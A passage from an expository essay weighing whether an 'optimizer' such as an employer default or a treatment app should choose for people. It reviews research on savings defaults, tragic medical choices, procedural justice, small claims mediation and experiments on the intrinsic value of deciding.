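The second term is what she loses while waiting. Requiring her to decide removes that loss, but she then has to act at once, even in a bad week for paperwork. Her expected loss is then the average effort over all periods.

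Suppose effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 1.75, so a required decision takes an average effort of 1, and suppose L is 0.2. A worker with β = 1 waits for an easy moment and switches in about the second period on average. Her effort and losses from waiting total 0.82, so she is better off with the default. A worker with β = 0.4 takes about five periods, and her total is 1.19, so she would be better off if her employer made her decide.

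The best arrangement for a whole workforce depends on how much people procrastinate and how much their ideal rates differ. If they procrastinate little and want similar rates, the employer should put the default in the middle. If they procrastinate a lot, the employer should require workers to choose a rate, even when their ideal rates differ only slightly. If they procrastinate little but want very different rates, a default near one end of the range is best, because people at the other end lose so much by staying that they switch immediately. The best default is therefore not always the one that the fewest people opt out of.

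All of this assumes that workers know their ideal savings rate better than their employer does. Carroll and colleagues think this is realistic. In a survey they cite, workers put their ideal rate at 14% of pay on average, close to what many financial experts would recommend, and two-thirds of households recognized that they were saving too little. It is less realistic to assume that workers know best how to invest the money, since professional planners do this better than ordinary households. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest requiring employees to choose a contribution rate while investing the money in a default fund.

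Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, show that the best default, and how much good it does, depends on whether people stay with it because switching is a nuisance, they procrastinate, they aren't paying attention, or the default influences their idea of a sensible contribution rate. Requiring people to decide is an obvious remedy for procrastination and inattention, but it does much less for someone who has no idea what to choose, which is where an optimizer has most to offer.

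### Painful choices and long menus

A person may know which option is best and still suffer from having to choose it. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analyzed 19 interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died after life support was withdrawn or limited. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, while doctors had made it in the ten French cases, as was usual in French neonatal care.

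The American parents often spoke of guilt. One mother said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents, who had lost a child in the same way, mentioned guilt, and they generally seemed to be coping better. Some of them, however, minded that nobody had asked them. Most of the Americans seemed satisfied to have taken part but wished they had not had the burden of deciding. Parents in both countries wanted full information about their child.

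Botti and colleagues acknowledge that nineteen interviews in two countries cannot isolate the effect of choosing. The French doctors gave parents less information about alternatives, perhaps partly to spare them uncertainty. American parents had to deal with changing medical teams, and people in the two countries may differ in how much they trust doctors. American parents also lacked complete control, since doctors often offered the option of withdrawing treatment only when a baby was close to death.

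Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which people imagined being the parents of a very ill premature baby. In the first, they randomly assigned 177 Cornell students to make the decision or to read that the doctors had decided to withdraw treatment. Only some of the second group learned about the alternative. According to Medical Xpress (2009), people who chose were more confident that the decision was the best one but felt worse. They felt better when doctors described withdrawal as the only thing to do. Random assignment rules out differences between France and the United States as an explanation, but imagining a child's death for 15 minutes is a poor approximation of living through one.

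The interviews and experiments make it plausible that c is negative for how people feel after a tragic choice. These results do not support keeping parents in the dark or leaving them out of the discussion. A doctor who explains the situation fully and then takes responsibility for the recommendation might spare parents much of the guilt. The results also do not carry over easily to ordinary decisions, which usually include at least one option a person can be glad to have picked.

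Defenders of optimizers sometimes make the broader claim that too many options make everyday choices a burden too, which psychologists call *choice overload*. The evidence for a general effect is weak. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, though results varied widely. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload*, found that larger assortments do more harm when the options are hard to compare or people are unsure what they want. A patient choosing among sixteen antidepressants is more likely to meet those conditions than a shopper looking for her usual jam. Even so, an optimizer can cut a long list to three or four good options and leave the final choice to the person.

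### Doubts about the planner

The argument for optimizers depends on their wanting what is best for the people they choose for. Carroll and colleagues assume a benign planner, but real employers have other interests. An employer that matches contributions pays less when employees save less, and when employees leave, it keeps any matching contributions that have not vested. Before a 2006 law encouraged automatic enrollment, about three-quarters of American companies that used it set the default at 2% or 3% of pay, while employees who made an active choice saved about 7%. Employers may have set low defaults to protect their budgets, but they may also have wanted to avoid complaints about smaller paychecks, and a low default can be the best one in Carroll and colleagues' model. An employee who sees only the default cannot tell which motive produced it.

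The right to opt out protects people less than it seems to, because inertia keeps them in bad defaults as well as good ones. Carroll and colleagues cite research in which many employees stayed out of their 401(k) even though they were giving up large, certain gains. The more an optimizer relies on people not objecting, the less their silence counts as evidence that it has chosen well.

Even a well-meaning planner has trouble serving a varied group with one default. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a firm that employs both young single parents who are short of cash and older workers who need to build up savings quickly. An employer could set different defaults by age or salary, but it usually doesn't know about a spouse's savings or an expected inheritance, which an employee choosing for herself can take into account. Many employers also worry about the legal risk of treating employees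 differently.

Another worry is that people who never choose may never learn how. Choi and colleagues describe a finding by Choukhmane that seems to fit. Automatically enrolled workers were less likely to save in their next job if they had to sign up for the plan there. The effect disappeared when the next employer also enrolled them automatically. Perhaps they had learned from the first job to expect saving to happen without any action of their own. But they may also have felt less need to save because they had already put money aside, which would be a reasonable decision rather than a failure to learn.

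Other evidence suggests that defaults do not make people permanently passive. At the firms that introduced automatic enrollment alone, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month, both among those the firm had enrolled and among those who had signed up themselves. Choi and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which good defaults improved people's other decisions by leaving them more attention for those decisions.

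## The view that a fair hearing matters more than control

An employee whose savings are put in a default fund has usually had no say in the decision. The same was true of most people who were given no choice in the motivation experiments. People who chose for themselves both expressed a view and made the decision, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of each. Researchers on *procedural justice*, meaning the fairness people see in how a decision is made, think that much of the benefit comes from expressing the view. If they are right, an optimizer can keep control of the decision with little loss, as long as it lets people express their views first.

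In the notation used earlier, let h be the gain from getting a hearing while the optimizer still decides. An optimizer that listens and then picks something other than the preferred option gets q(o) + h, so it does better than self-choice if

q(o) − q(s) > m + c − h.

On this view, the effect of being heard (h) is nearly as large as the effect of choosing (c). By listening, the optimizer can also learn which option the person prefers, and so can provide the match effect too. With the earlier figures (a quality of 50, a match effect of 4 and a choosing effect of 1), an optimizer that hears the patient out and assigns the option she wanted reaches 54 + h, which equals the 55 from self-choice if h is 1.

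### Why being heard might matter

This research builds on *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker. They had people take part in simulated disputes under different procedures, including adversarial ones, in which each side presents its own case, and inquisitorial ones, in which an official investigates for both sides. Participants generally thought the adversarial procedure was fairer, even when they lost.

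Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing decision control from *process control*, which is control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. In an American trial, the parties have much of the process control, while the judge or jury has the decision control. In mediation, where a neutral person helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one, the parties have both. Thibaut and Walker thought that people in a serious conflict would willingly give up decision control, since they might never agree by themselves. But they would want to keep process control, because presenting their own case gives them a better chance of a just result. On this account, people value a hearing because it lets them influence the decision indirectly, so a hearing that cannot influence it should be worth nothing to them.

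Allan Lind and Tom Tyler (1988) added another reason in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*. People care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and they learn about it from how those in authority treat them. An official who listens carefully to a woman shows her that her views deserve attention, so the hearing can be worth having even if it doesn't change the decision. Software may not be able to give this signal, since a program can record a comment without anyone paying attention to it. Cropanzano et al. (2001) review both explanations along with a moral one, that people care about fairness for its own sake.

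### A hearing after the decision

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested the two explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. Some students gave their opinion before an experimenter set them a goal for a task. Others gave it afterward, when it could no longer change the goal, and the rest had no chance to comment. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterward still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. The students' sense of control accounted for some but not all of the benefit of speaking.

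Both explanations therefore have some support. Influence, or the hope of it, would explain why speaking before a decision differs from speaking after it, but cannot easily explain why speaking afterward differs from saying nothing.

*Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* reports a survey of 157 production workers about their company's budgeting. Its results support the importance of influence more strongly. Voice was associated with fairness through the workers' sense of control, and the survey did not confirm a separate benefit from self-expression. The experiment is better evidence on cause because it varied when people spoke. But a student who meets an experimenter once has little reason to resent a late hearing. Production workers see budget after budget and can learn whether their comments ever change one, so expression without influence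 may well be worth less to them.

### Assigned goals and agreed goals

A procedure can seem fair without making anyone work harder. *It Was Science at Its Best*, an article from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a disagreement between the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez over whether people do more when they help set their own goals. Latham argued that taking part made no substantial difference to commitment or performance. Erez argued that people accept a goal more readily after discussing it in a group, and that this acceptance predicts how well they perform. Both had experiments that supported their position.

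Latham and Erez agreed to design new experiments together, with Edwin Locke, another researcher on goals, as mediator. Each first went through the other's studies. The most important difference turned out to be how the experimenter announced an assigned goal. In Latham's studies the experimenter explained what the goal was for and encouraged people to reach it, a style that became known as "tell and sell", while in Erez's the experimenter simply told people what to do. *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (Latham, Erez and Locke, 1988) reports the joint experiments. People with an assigned goal performed about as well as people who had helped set theirs when the experimenter gave a reason, but worse when the experimenter was curt.

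Much of the apparent benefit of taking part therefore came from comparing it with a brusque order. If an optimizer explains its pick, people might likewise put in most of the effort they give to their own choices, as self-determination theory predicts.

"Selling" a goal included a friendly manner and encouragement as well as a reason, so the explanation may not account for the whole effect. The tasks were also short, and few people have strong feelings about how many items they should complete in a laboratory, so the match effect was probably close to zero. A patient who dreads weight gain does have strong feelings about taking a drug that causes it, even if her doctor explains why she should. A plausible reason for a bad goal might have worked just as well. Explanation can make people follow an optimizer's picks more closely, which helps them only if the picks are good.

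Jerald Greenberg (1990) found a similar effect outside the laboratory, in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*. A manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Management explained the reasons at length and expressed regret at one plant, but said very little at the other. Theft rose at both, but much less where management had explained itself. With only one plant in each condition, some other difference between them could be responsible. Still, the employees were losing real money, and the explanation did not change how much they lost.

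*Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Participation* (Latham, Winters and Locke, 1994), a later study, suggests that people who take part contribute more than goodwill. Helping to work out a strategy for the task improved their performance, but helping to set the goal did not when assigned goals were equally hard. People doing a job often know things that the person assigning it doesn't, so an optimizer that listens to them may make a better decision as well as a more acceptable one. That improvement is part of q, and the optimizer gets it without giving up any control.

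### Court settlements and court rulings

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test durability. The best-known evidence on whether people keep agreements better than orders comes from small claims courts, where researchers can check whether defendants pay. The main analysis in *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (McEwen and Maiman, 1984) covers 316 cases in which the defendant ended up owing money, from six Maine courts that handled claims of up to $800.

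Some of these defendants settled through a mediator, usually in a session of 20 to 40 minutes. Others went before a judge, either directly or after mediation failed, and a few settled with the plaintiff while waiting. A settlement became the court's judgment once the judge approved it, so it had the same legal force as a ruling. The researchers relied mainly on plaintiffs to report what defendants had paid, and followed up on unpaid cases six to eighteen months after the court date.

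| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid in part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement with a mediator | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Ruling after failed mediation | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Settlement without a mediator | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Ruling without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

McEwen and Maiman think consent explains much of the difference. A defendant who could have refused a settlement bears some responsibility for it, even if she agreed under pressure. She has also committed herself in front of a witness.

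Selection could have biased the comparison because the courts did not assign cases at random, though they often gave the parties no choice. Some judges sent every contested case to mediation, and other cases went to trial because no mediator was free. Among defendants who settled with a mediator, having chosen the procedure made little difference to payment, as 82.2% of those who had chosen mediation paid in full, compared with 78.0% of those whom the court had sent there.

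Selection could also enter later, because about 35% of mediations ended without an agreement, and the defendants who settled may have been the ones who were ready to pay. One check is to count everyone who tried mediation, including those who failed to agree and then got a ruling. On McEwen and Maiman's figures, 76% of these defendants paid in full, compared with 44.5% of those who went straight to trial.

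Settlements without a mediator fit the explanation less well. These defendants had at least as much control as any others, but they paid in full only slightly more often than defendants who got a ruling. Most of them were individuals, who pay less reliably than businesses, but the pattern holds among individuals too: 40% paid in full after settling by themselves, 36% after an ordinary trial and 73% after mediation. Complete refusals to pay were less common among defendants who had consented, but the mediator seems to have made full payment more likely in a way that consent alone did not.

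### Were the mediated cases different?

Neil Vidmar offered another explanation in *The Small Claims Court* (1984), a study of a court in Ontario. His central idea is *admitted liability*, the extent to which a defendant accepts that he owes something. Someone sued for $750 may agree that he owes $500 and dispute only the rest. Because he already accepts an obligation, he may be both more willing to settle and more likely to pay. In Ontario, mediation settled 74% of cases in which the defendant admitted part of the debt, compared with 51% of those in which the defendant denied owing anything.

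In *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, McEwen and Maiman (1986) replied to Vidmar by splitting his data according to whether defendants had admitted part of the debt. Among those who had, 93% paid at least some of it after mediation and 84% did after a trial. Among those who had denied everything, all 8 paid something after mediation, but only 48% of 29 did after a trial. Mediation thus appeared to help most in the cases where Vidmar's explanation does not apply, though eight defendants are too few to support a firm conclusion. Among defendants in a newer Maine sample who paid anything, 84% of those who had gone to mediation paid without further legal action, compared with 51% of those who had gone to trial.

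Vidmar was not persuaded that mediated defendants paid because they had consented. *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes* (Vidmar, 1987) describes 204 mediation hearings that his team observed. Defendants who owed money got hints, some of them blunt, that they had better pay and could face penalties if they didn't. In 73 trials, no judge discussed payment. Mediated defendants may therefore have paid because somebody in authority told them to, which is close to the opposite of consent. Vidmar accepted that neither his data nor the Maine data could settle the question.

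Wissler (1995), in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, found much smaller differences in four Boston-area courts. Six to twelve weeks after court, 62% of defendants with a mediated settlement had paid in full, compared with 60% of those who had only a trial and 71% of those who had a trial after failed mediation. Among all defendants who tried mediation, the figure was 66%, six points higher than for trial alone. Neither admitting liability nor choosing the procedure predicted payment. Far fewer people from the trial-only group agreed to an interview. If more responsible defendants were more willing to talk, that would hide some of mediation's advantage. Wissler doubts that this explains the result, because payment was also high after failed mediation, where the response rate was much higher.

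Boston litigants found mediation fairer than trial. On a five-point scale, those who settled rated the fairness of the process at 4.35, and those who had only a trial rated it at 3.73. People whose mediation failed still rated it at 4.38, but rated their later trial at only 3.43. Since the mediation had not settled their cases, this looks like evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake. Litigants' judgments of the process were also more closely tied to the chance to present their case than to control over the outcome.

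The order was reversed for satisfaction with the outcome itself. Control over the outcome strongly predicted it, and the chance to present one's case added nothing once Wissler accounted for the other features of the process. Being heard seems to improve what people think of the court more than what they think of the result. Defendants who thought the process or the outcome fair did not pay significantly more of what they owed, but those who thought the session had been thorough paid more.

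That last result makes it harder to compare mediation with trial. Small claims trials can be hurried, and Boston litigants described mediation as longer, more open and more thorough. A mediated defendant therefore gets a better hearing as well as more control. If mediation does improve payment, the better hearing could be the reason, and so could a practical feature such as a payment schedule. In Boston, 31% of mediated agreements had the defendant pay something immediately, while almost no rulings did.

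Donohue and Atkin (2004), in *District Court, Small Claims Division Mediation in Michigan*, surveyed 600 plaintiffs and found full or partial payment in 79% of mediated cases and 56% of other cases. Their survey is open to the same objections as the Maine study. Random assignment would help, but as Wissler notes, researchers cannot randomly assign people to reach an agreement. They can compare everyone sent to mediation with everyone sent to court, whether or not the parties settled.

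Robert Emery and colleagues did this with American parents who were fighting over custody, and *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation* (2001) reports on the families 12 years later. In the mediation group, parents who lived apart from their children saw them more often and took more part in raising them. These families had also changed the children's living arrangements more often, apparently because the parents cooperated better. The study began with only 71 families, and about five hours with a skilled mediator could help parents in many ways besides giving them control. Even so, the study is the strongest evidence here that a negotiated process can have lasting effects. It also suggests that durability should not always mean sticking to the original terms, since a family that adjusts its arrangements as the children grow may be doing better than one that never does.

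### Fair treatment by the police

Tyler applied the same ideas to people who have almost no control over the decision. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate, meaning that they felt they ought to obey them, reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering. Legitimacy predicted this better than the perceived risk of punishment did. Legitimacy in turn depended more on whether people thought officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. If these links are causal, a driver who gets a ticket from a polite officer willing to hear her side will be more likely to obey the law afterward.

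Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (2017) reviewed the evidence for that chain in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*. They found that people who think the police are fair tend to see them as legitimate, and that people who see them as legitimate tend to report obeying the law. But most of the studies were correlational, and Nagin and Telep saw little evidence that changing how officers behave changes how much people comply. A law-abiding person from a quiet neighborhood may have pleasant encounters with the police, think well of them and obey the law, without any of these causing the others. Interviewing people twice helps establish which attitude came first, but it doesn't remove such differences in background.

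In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues randomly assigned 28 officers and 120 crime hot spots in three cities to either procedural justice or a standard condition. Officers in the procedural justice group took an intensive five-day course in giving people a voice, staying neutral, treating people with respect and showing that their motives were trustworthy. Observers watched how officers behaved on the street. The trial lasted nine months per site on average, according to the National Policing Institute's *Intensive Specialized Training of Police Officers Leads to Reduced Crime*.

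The training led officers to treat people more fairly and make many fewer arrests. Weisburd and colleagues also found that recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the standard hot spots, and that residents were less likely to think the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But residents of the two kinds of hot spot did not differ significantly in how fair or legitimate they thought the police were.

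The trial answers part of Nagin and Telep's criticism, because random assignment makes it likely that the program itself reduced crime. It gives less support to Tyler's explanation that fair treatment works by making the police seem legitimate, because there was no clear sign that legitimacy rose. Perhaps too few residents had dealt with the trained officers for a survey to detect a change. Or crime may have fallen for another reason, such as a difference in how the trained officers spent their time. With so few officers, a handful of unusually good ones could also have affected the results.

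### Hearings that change nothing

If people like being heard even when it is too late to affect the decision, an unscrupulous optimizer could hold hearings and ignore the testimony. Employers and planners sometimes do something similar when they ask for comments on a plan they have already settled. Research on voice, or having a say in a decision, suggests that this can backfire. Robert Folger, David Rosenfield and colleagues (1979), in *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*, found that voice generally made people more content with an unfavorable outcome, but that the benefit could disappear or reverse when they learned that their peers also thought the outcome unfair. Folger called this the *frustration effect*.

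The students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment may have reacted well to a late hearing because the experimenter did not pretend that the goal was still open. In a sham consultation, the decision-maker promises people influence and then withholds it. Those who find out have lost the decision and also learned that the decision-maker was willing to mislead them. On Lind and Tyler's account, people value a genuine hearing because it shows respect, so a sham that shows contempt should be worse than no hearing at all.

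Suspicion also depends on who is listening. In *Procedural Justice and Participation*, Ronald Cohen (1985) pointed out that a judge usually has no stake in a case, while an employer who consults workers about pay gains from paying them less, so the workers have good reason to wonder whether the consultation is meant to keep them quiet. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel (2012) surveyed staff at a Dutch health care organization. Staff who had the opportunity to speak, but thought their managers had no intention of considering what they said, spoke up less, and there was more conflict among colleagues. The survey cannot show whether the distrust or the conflict came first, since people in a quarrelsome department may be more inclined to distrust their managers.

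A genuine hearing can be hard to tell from a sham, because a decision-maker may listen in good faith and still be right to keep to the original plan. McEwen and Maiman suggest judging whether consent is real by whether people sometimes refuse, as about a third of the Maine litigants did. A similar test for hearings is how often the decision changes afterward. A treatment app fails that test if it asks every patient which side effects worry her most but would recommend the same cream whatever she answered.

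## The view that the right to choose has worth of its own

Suppose an acne app bases its recommendation on a patient's answers and prescribes the cream she would have picked. Her skin clears just as well as if she had picked it herself. Some philosophers think she has still lost something, because the decision was hers to make. They can hold this view without claiming that people choose well or that choosing makes them try harder.

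### Mill and Sen on choice

John Stuart Mill gave a classic defense of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He gives three reasons why people should not simply live by custom. A custom may rest on narrow or misread experience, or it may be sound in general but wrong for a particular person. Third, even if the custom is good and suits him, following it only because it is the custom gives him no practice in judging what is best. Mill concedes that someone might stay on a good path without ever using his judgment, but he asks what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being".

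The first two objections don't apply to an accurate optimizer, but the third does. Part of the third is still a claim about results, that people who never decide get worse at deciding. Mill goes beyond results when he counts individuality as a part of well-being and not just a means to it. He doesn't want people to ignore advice, and he thinks it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before them. Accepting a doctor's recommendation is a choice in Mill's sense if the patient weighed it first, but not if the patient accepts every recommendation out of habit. Mill's argument covers only matters that mainly concern the person deciding, so it applies more directly to choosing an acne treatment than to managing a town's water supply.

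The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen separates choice from results more clearly. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he imagines a woman called Natasha who has decided to go out for the evening. If some authority makes her stay in and polish other people's shoes, she loses the chance to do what she wanted, which Sen calls the *opportunity aspect* of freedom. She also loses the *process aspect*, because someone has forced the decision on her. If the authority instead orders her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway but still loses the process aspect. Sen adds that she may lose a little opportunity too, if having alternatives is part of what opportunity means.

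Sen argues that measures of what people are able to do cannot capture the process aspect of freedom, which includes whether people are treated fairly. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men. A planner who cared only about giving everyone the same chance of a long life could therefore argue for giving women less care than men for the same illness. Sen thinks this would be unfair even if it equalized life expectancy.

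Natasha's case involves force, which most optimizers don't use. A saver who can leave a default fund whenever she likes keeps much more of her process freedom than Natasha does. Losing a choice also isn't always a serious wrong. Sen (2004) proposes that a freedom must pass a threshold of importance before it counts as a human right. Freedom from assault passes, but not freedom from phone calls by neighbors one detests.

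### How to put a price on a decision

If people value deciding for its own sake, they should be willing to give up money to do it. But people also keep decisions because they expect to decide better than anyone else would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013; published in *Econometrica* in 2014) reports an experiment that separates the two motives.

One participant, the principal, starts with the right to run a project. She can keep it or delegate it to another participant, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions, one of which pays the principal more and the other the agent. That person also chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and pays for the effort. The experiment then has four steps:

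1. The agent chooses a version and an effort level, in case he gets the decision.
2. Without seeing these, the principal states the lowest effort at which she would let him have it. She delegates only if his effort is at least that high.
3. She chooses her own version and effort, in case she keeps the decision.
4. Later, she puts a cash value on two lotteries based on her own choices, without learning where they came from. The *control lottery* has the odds and payoffs she would face if she kept the decision. The *delegation lottery* has those she would face if the agent just met her minimum and chose the version he prefers.

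It is in her interest to set the minimum honestly. If she sets it too high, she turns down agents who would have left her better off, and if she sets it too low, she accepts agents who leave her worse off. At the right minimum, keeping and delegating are equally attractive to her, so

value of control lottery + value of deciding = value of delegation lottery.

The value of deciding is therefore the gap between the two lotteries, which economists call a *control premium*.

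In one of the games, the principal gets 220 points if her version succeeds, 190 if the agent's version succeeds, and 100 if either fails. Effort costs her 0.01 points times its square. An effort of 60, which costs 36 points, is best for a principal who cares only about her average winnings.

| Principal's position | Chance of success | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
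| Keeps the decision, effort 60 | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| Delegates, agent's effort 40 | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| Delegates, agent's effort 60 | 60% | 190 | 100 | 154 |

If she puts no value on deciding, she should accept any agent whose effort is at least 40, because the agent pays for his own effort. If she insists on at least 60, she is treating the lottery she gets by keeping control, worth 136 points, as equal to the one she gets by delegating, worth 154. Deciding must then be worth 18 points to her, or about 13% of the value of the control lottery.

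Real participants may dislike risk or care what the agent earns, so Bartling and colleagues asked them to value the lotteries and did not rely on calculated averages alone. The same tastes affect both the minimum and the later valuations, so they cancel out. Across ten such games, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries on average. The gap was positive for 83% and negative for 16%. Measured by average winnings, as in the example, the gap was only 7.1%, so the size of the premium depends a good deal on the method.

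### What people are paying for

A principal who keeps the decision may want to avoid being subject to someone else's will, to have power over the other person, or to carry out her own plan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by changing the agent. They analyzed data from 274 principals in France and Japan. Some faced a human agent, and others faced a computer program that chose its effort at random. A third group faced the same program, but its choices determined the earnings of a person who had no say.

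When the agent is only a program, there is no other person to be independent of or have power over, so any remaining premium must come from what Ferreira and colleagues call *self-reliance*, the wish to carry out one's own decision. That premium was 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. Adding the passive person introduces power as a possible motive, and replacing the program with a human decision-maker introduces independence. Neither change reliably increased the premium, and in Japan both estimated effects were negative, though only weakly significant. On this evidence, people are as reluctant to hand a decision to software as to another person.

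Working in pairs can make the premium smaller or larger. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020), Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter repeated the original experiment and found a premium of 17.0% for individuals and 17.6% for two-person teams that had to agree on every choice. Among the teams, the premium was 8.6% in the 21 where both members were content with how they had decided, but 38.7% in the nine where someone felt excluded or had given up. The 38.7% figure is rough because it comes from only nine teams, classified by answers their members gave after the experiment.

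Buffat and colleagues treat the premium as a distortion, because a firm's owners want good results and don't benefit from a manager's enjoyment of being in charge. That is reasonable for a manager spending other people's money, but it doesn't apply to a patient, whose treatment is meant to serve their own welfare.

### Could the premium be a mistake?

Overconfidence, the most obvious alternative explanation, is unlikely because the chance of success depends only on the effort number, so the principal has no special skill to overrate. She might still feel luckier when she is in charge, so Bartling and colleagues offered principals the chance to pay to roll the dice that settled their winnings themselves. About 91% would pay nothing, and willingness to pay was unrelated to the premium.

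Distrust doesn't explain the premium well either, because the principal's minimum protects her from a lazy agent, and the delegation lottery already assumes that the agent chooses the version she likes less.

Confusion is harder to rule out. Some principals may have treated the minimum as an opening bid, or hoped that a high one would get them a better agent. Either mistake would look like a preference for control, and could occur as easily when the agent is a computer program as when it is a person. Bartling and colleagues explained the rule in detail and let principals revise their choices after seeing both lotteries side by side. The minimums also moved in the right direction from game to game. This makes it unlikely that principals were answering at random, but some may still have set their minimums too high throughout. The lower premium in harmonious teams would fit this explanation,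 since people who talk a problem through may catch each other's errors.

A later experiment avoids the problem because it has no minimum to set. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, first gave each participant ten choices between two lotteries, adjusting one prize until they found a pair she liked equally. They then asked how much she would pay to pick between the two herself instead of letting another participant pick. Since she liked both equally, she had no reason to care which one was picked.

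On average, the 1,422 participants would pay 67 points to choose, about 5% of what either lottery was worth to them. The median was only 12 points, less than 1% of the average payout of the lottery that stayed fixed. About 54% would pay something and 19% nothing. The other 27% preferred not to choose, and would turn down a small bonus for choosing. Participants whose earlier choices were highly consistent had almost the same average, so careless answers don't explain the result. Willingness to pay was not related to trust in other people, or to questionnaire scores for how much autonomy people feel they have.

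When a coin toss replaced the other participant, the average fell to 33 points. Among the most consistent participants it fell to 15, which is not distinguishable from zero. These results seem to conflict with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that a human agent made no difference. This may be because the principals in Ferreira and colleagues' study had a plan of their own, while Freundt and colleagues' participants had no reason to favor either lottery. People without a plan may mind mainly that somebody else is deciding for them.

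Together, the experiments make it likely that many people value deciding for its own sake. But the typical value is probably well below 17%, and a substantial minority would rather not decide.

### From lotteries to hospitals and town halls

The Zurich participants earned about $80 each, mostly from lotteries that had little lasting importance to them. The premium roughly doubled when Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs, so it isn't just a small fixed sum that people pay for the fun of being in charge. But the largest prize was worth only about 34 Swiss francs, and we can't infer from that what a patient would give up to choose her own cancer treatment.

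Mill would expect a choice that shapes a life to matter far more than a bet. People may also want to keep such a choice even when it is painful. The American parents who had decided to withdraw life support from their babies often spoke of guilt, but most still seemed satisfied to have taken part in the decision. Bartling and colleagues don't claim that every decision right is valuable, and they found a smaller premium when the principal's interests clashed more with the agent's. Political decisions resemble these experiments even less, because a voter shares control with thousands of others. Ferreira and colleagues warn that their setting is abstract.

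The experiments also don't cover cases like Natasha's. A principal who delegates has decided who will choose, but nobody asked Natasha. The people who would pay to avoid choosing may therefore object just as strongly if someone takes a decision from them without asking. A patient who tells her doctor to choose is using her right to decide, and an optimizer that chooses at a person's request doesn't violate that right.

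### Adding the value to a welfare comparison

Let r be what holding the decision is worth to the person, apart from any effect on results, measured in the same points as the outcome. Self-choice is then worth q(s) + m + c + r, and an optimizer that imposes a different option does better only if

q(o) − q(s) > m + c + r.

In the earlier example, self-choice produced a result of 55, and the imposed option had a quality of 56. But if r, the worth of choosing itself, is 2, self-choice is worth 57, and a patient given the imposed option is worse off overall despite having better skin. For someone who dislikes choosing, r is negative, and the optimizer needs a smaller advantage.

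A clinical trial can detect c, which changes the patient's skin or blood pressure, but it can't detect r. If the trial measures satisfaction, though, the score may already include some of r, and adding r separately would count that part twice. Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure of r. Freundt and colleagues point out that they observed only people who had the option of deciding. Someone who never had that option might not miss it, and might even be better off. Sen would reply that such a person has less freedom whether or not she notices.

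Treating r as a number assumes that a large enough gain in quality can outweigh it. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that rights are limits on what anyone may do to a person. On that view, no improvement in a competent adult's skin would justify forcing a treatment on her. Sen prefers to count the violation of a freedom as a bad consequence and weigh it with the others, so he can oppose imposing the cream and still allow exceptions.

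An optimizer that counts only results leaves r out because a given cream gets the same score whoever picked it. Sen describes the same omission in standard economics. Under the usual theory, a shopper who loses every option except the one she would have bought is as well off as before. Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, also sees a case for counting how people chose and what else they could have had. Better predictions about acne would not fix the omission, because the optimizer would still have to compare ways of deciding, including letting the person choose, as well as creams.

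## Does choosing a treatment help beyond receiving the preferred one?

Patients who choose their own treatment also get the one they prefer, so most studies can't separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of getting the preferred treatment. Some clinical trials can, because some patients who aren't given a choice happen to get the treatment they wanted. If patients who choose do better than those patients on the same mix of treatments, the difference is the choosing effect, c.

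### How trials take account of preferences

In a *partially randomized preference trial*, researchers randomize the patients who agree to it and give the others the treatment they ask for. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 59 young people who had early signs of anorexia. Their parents and other carers strongly preferred family therapy to individual therapy, and refusals of random assignment rose to 75%. The researchers then added a group for families who wanted to choose.

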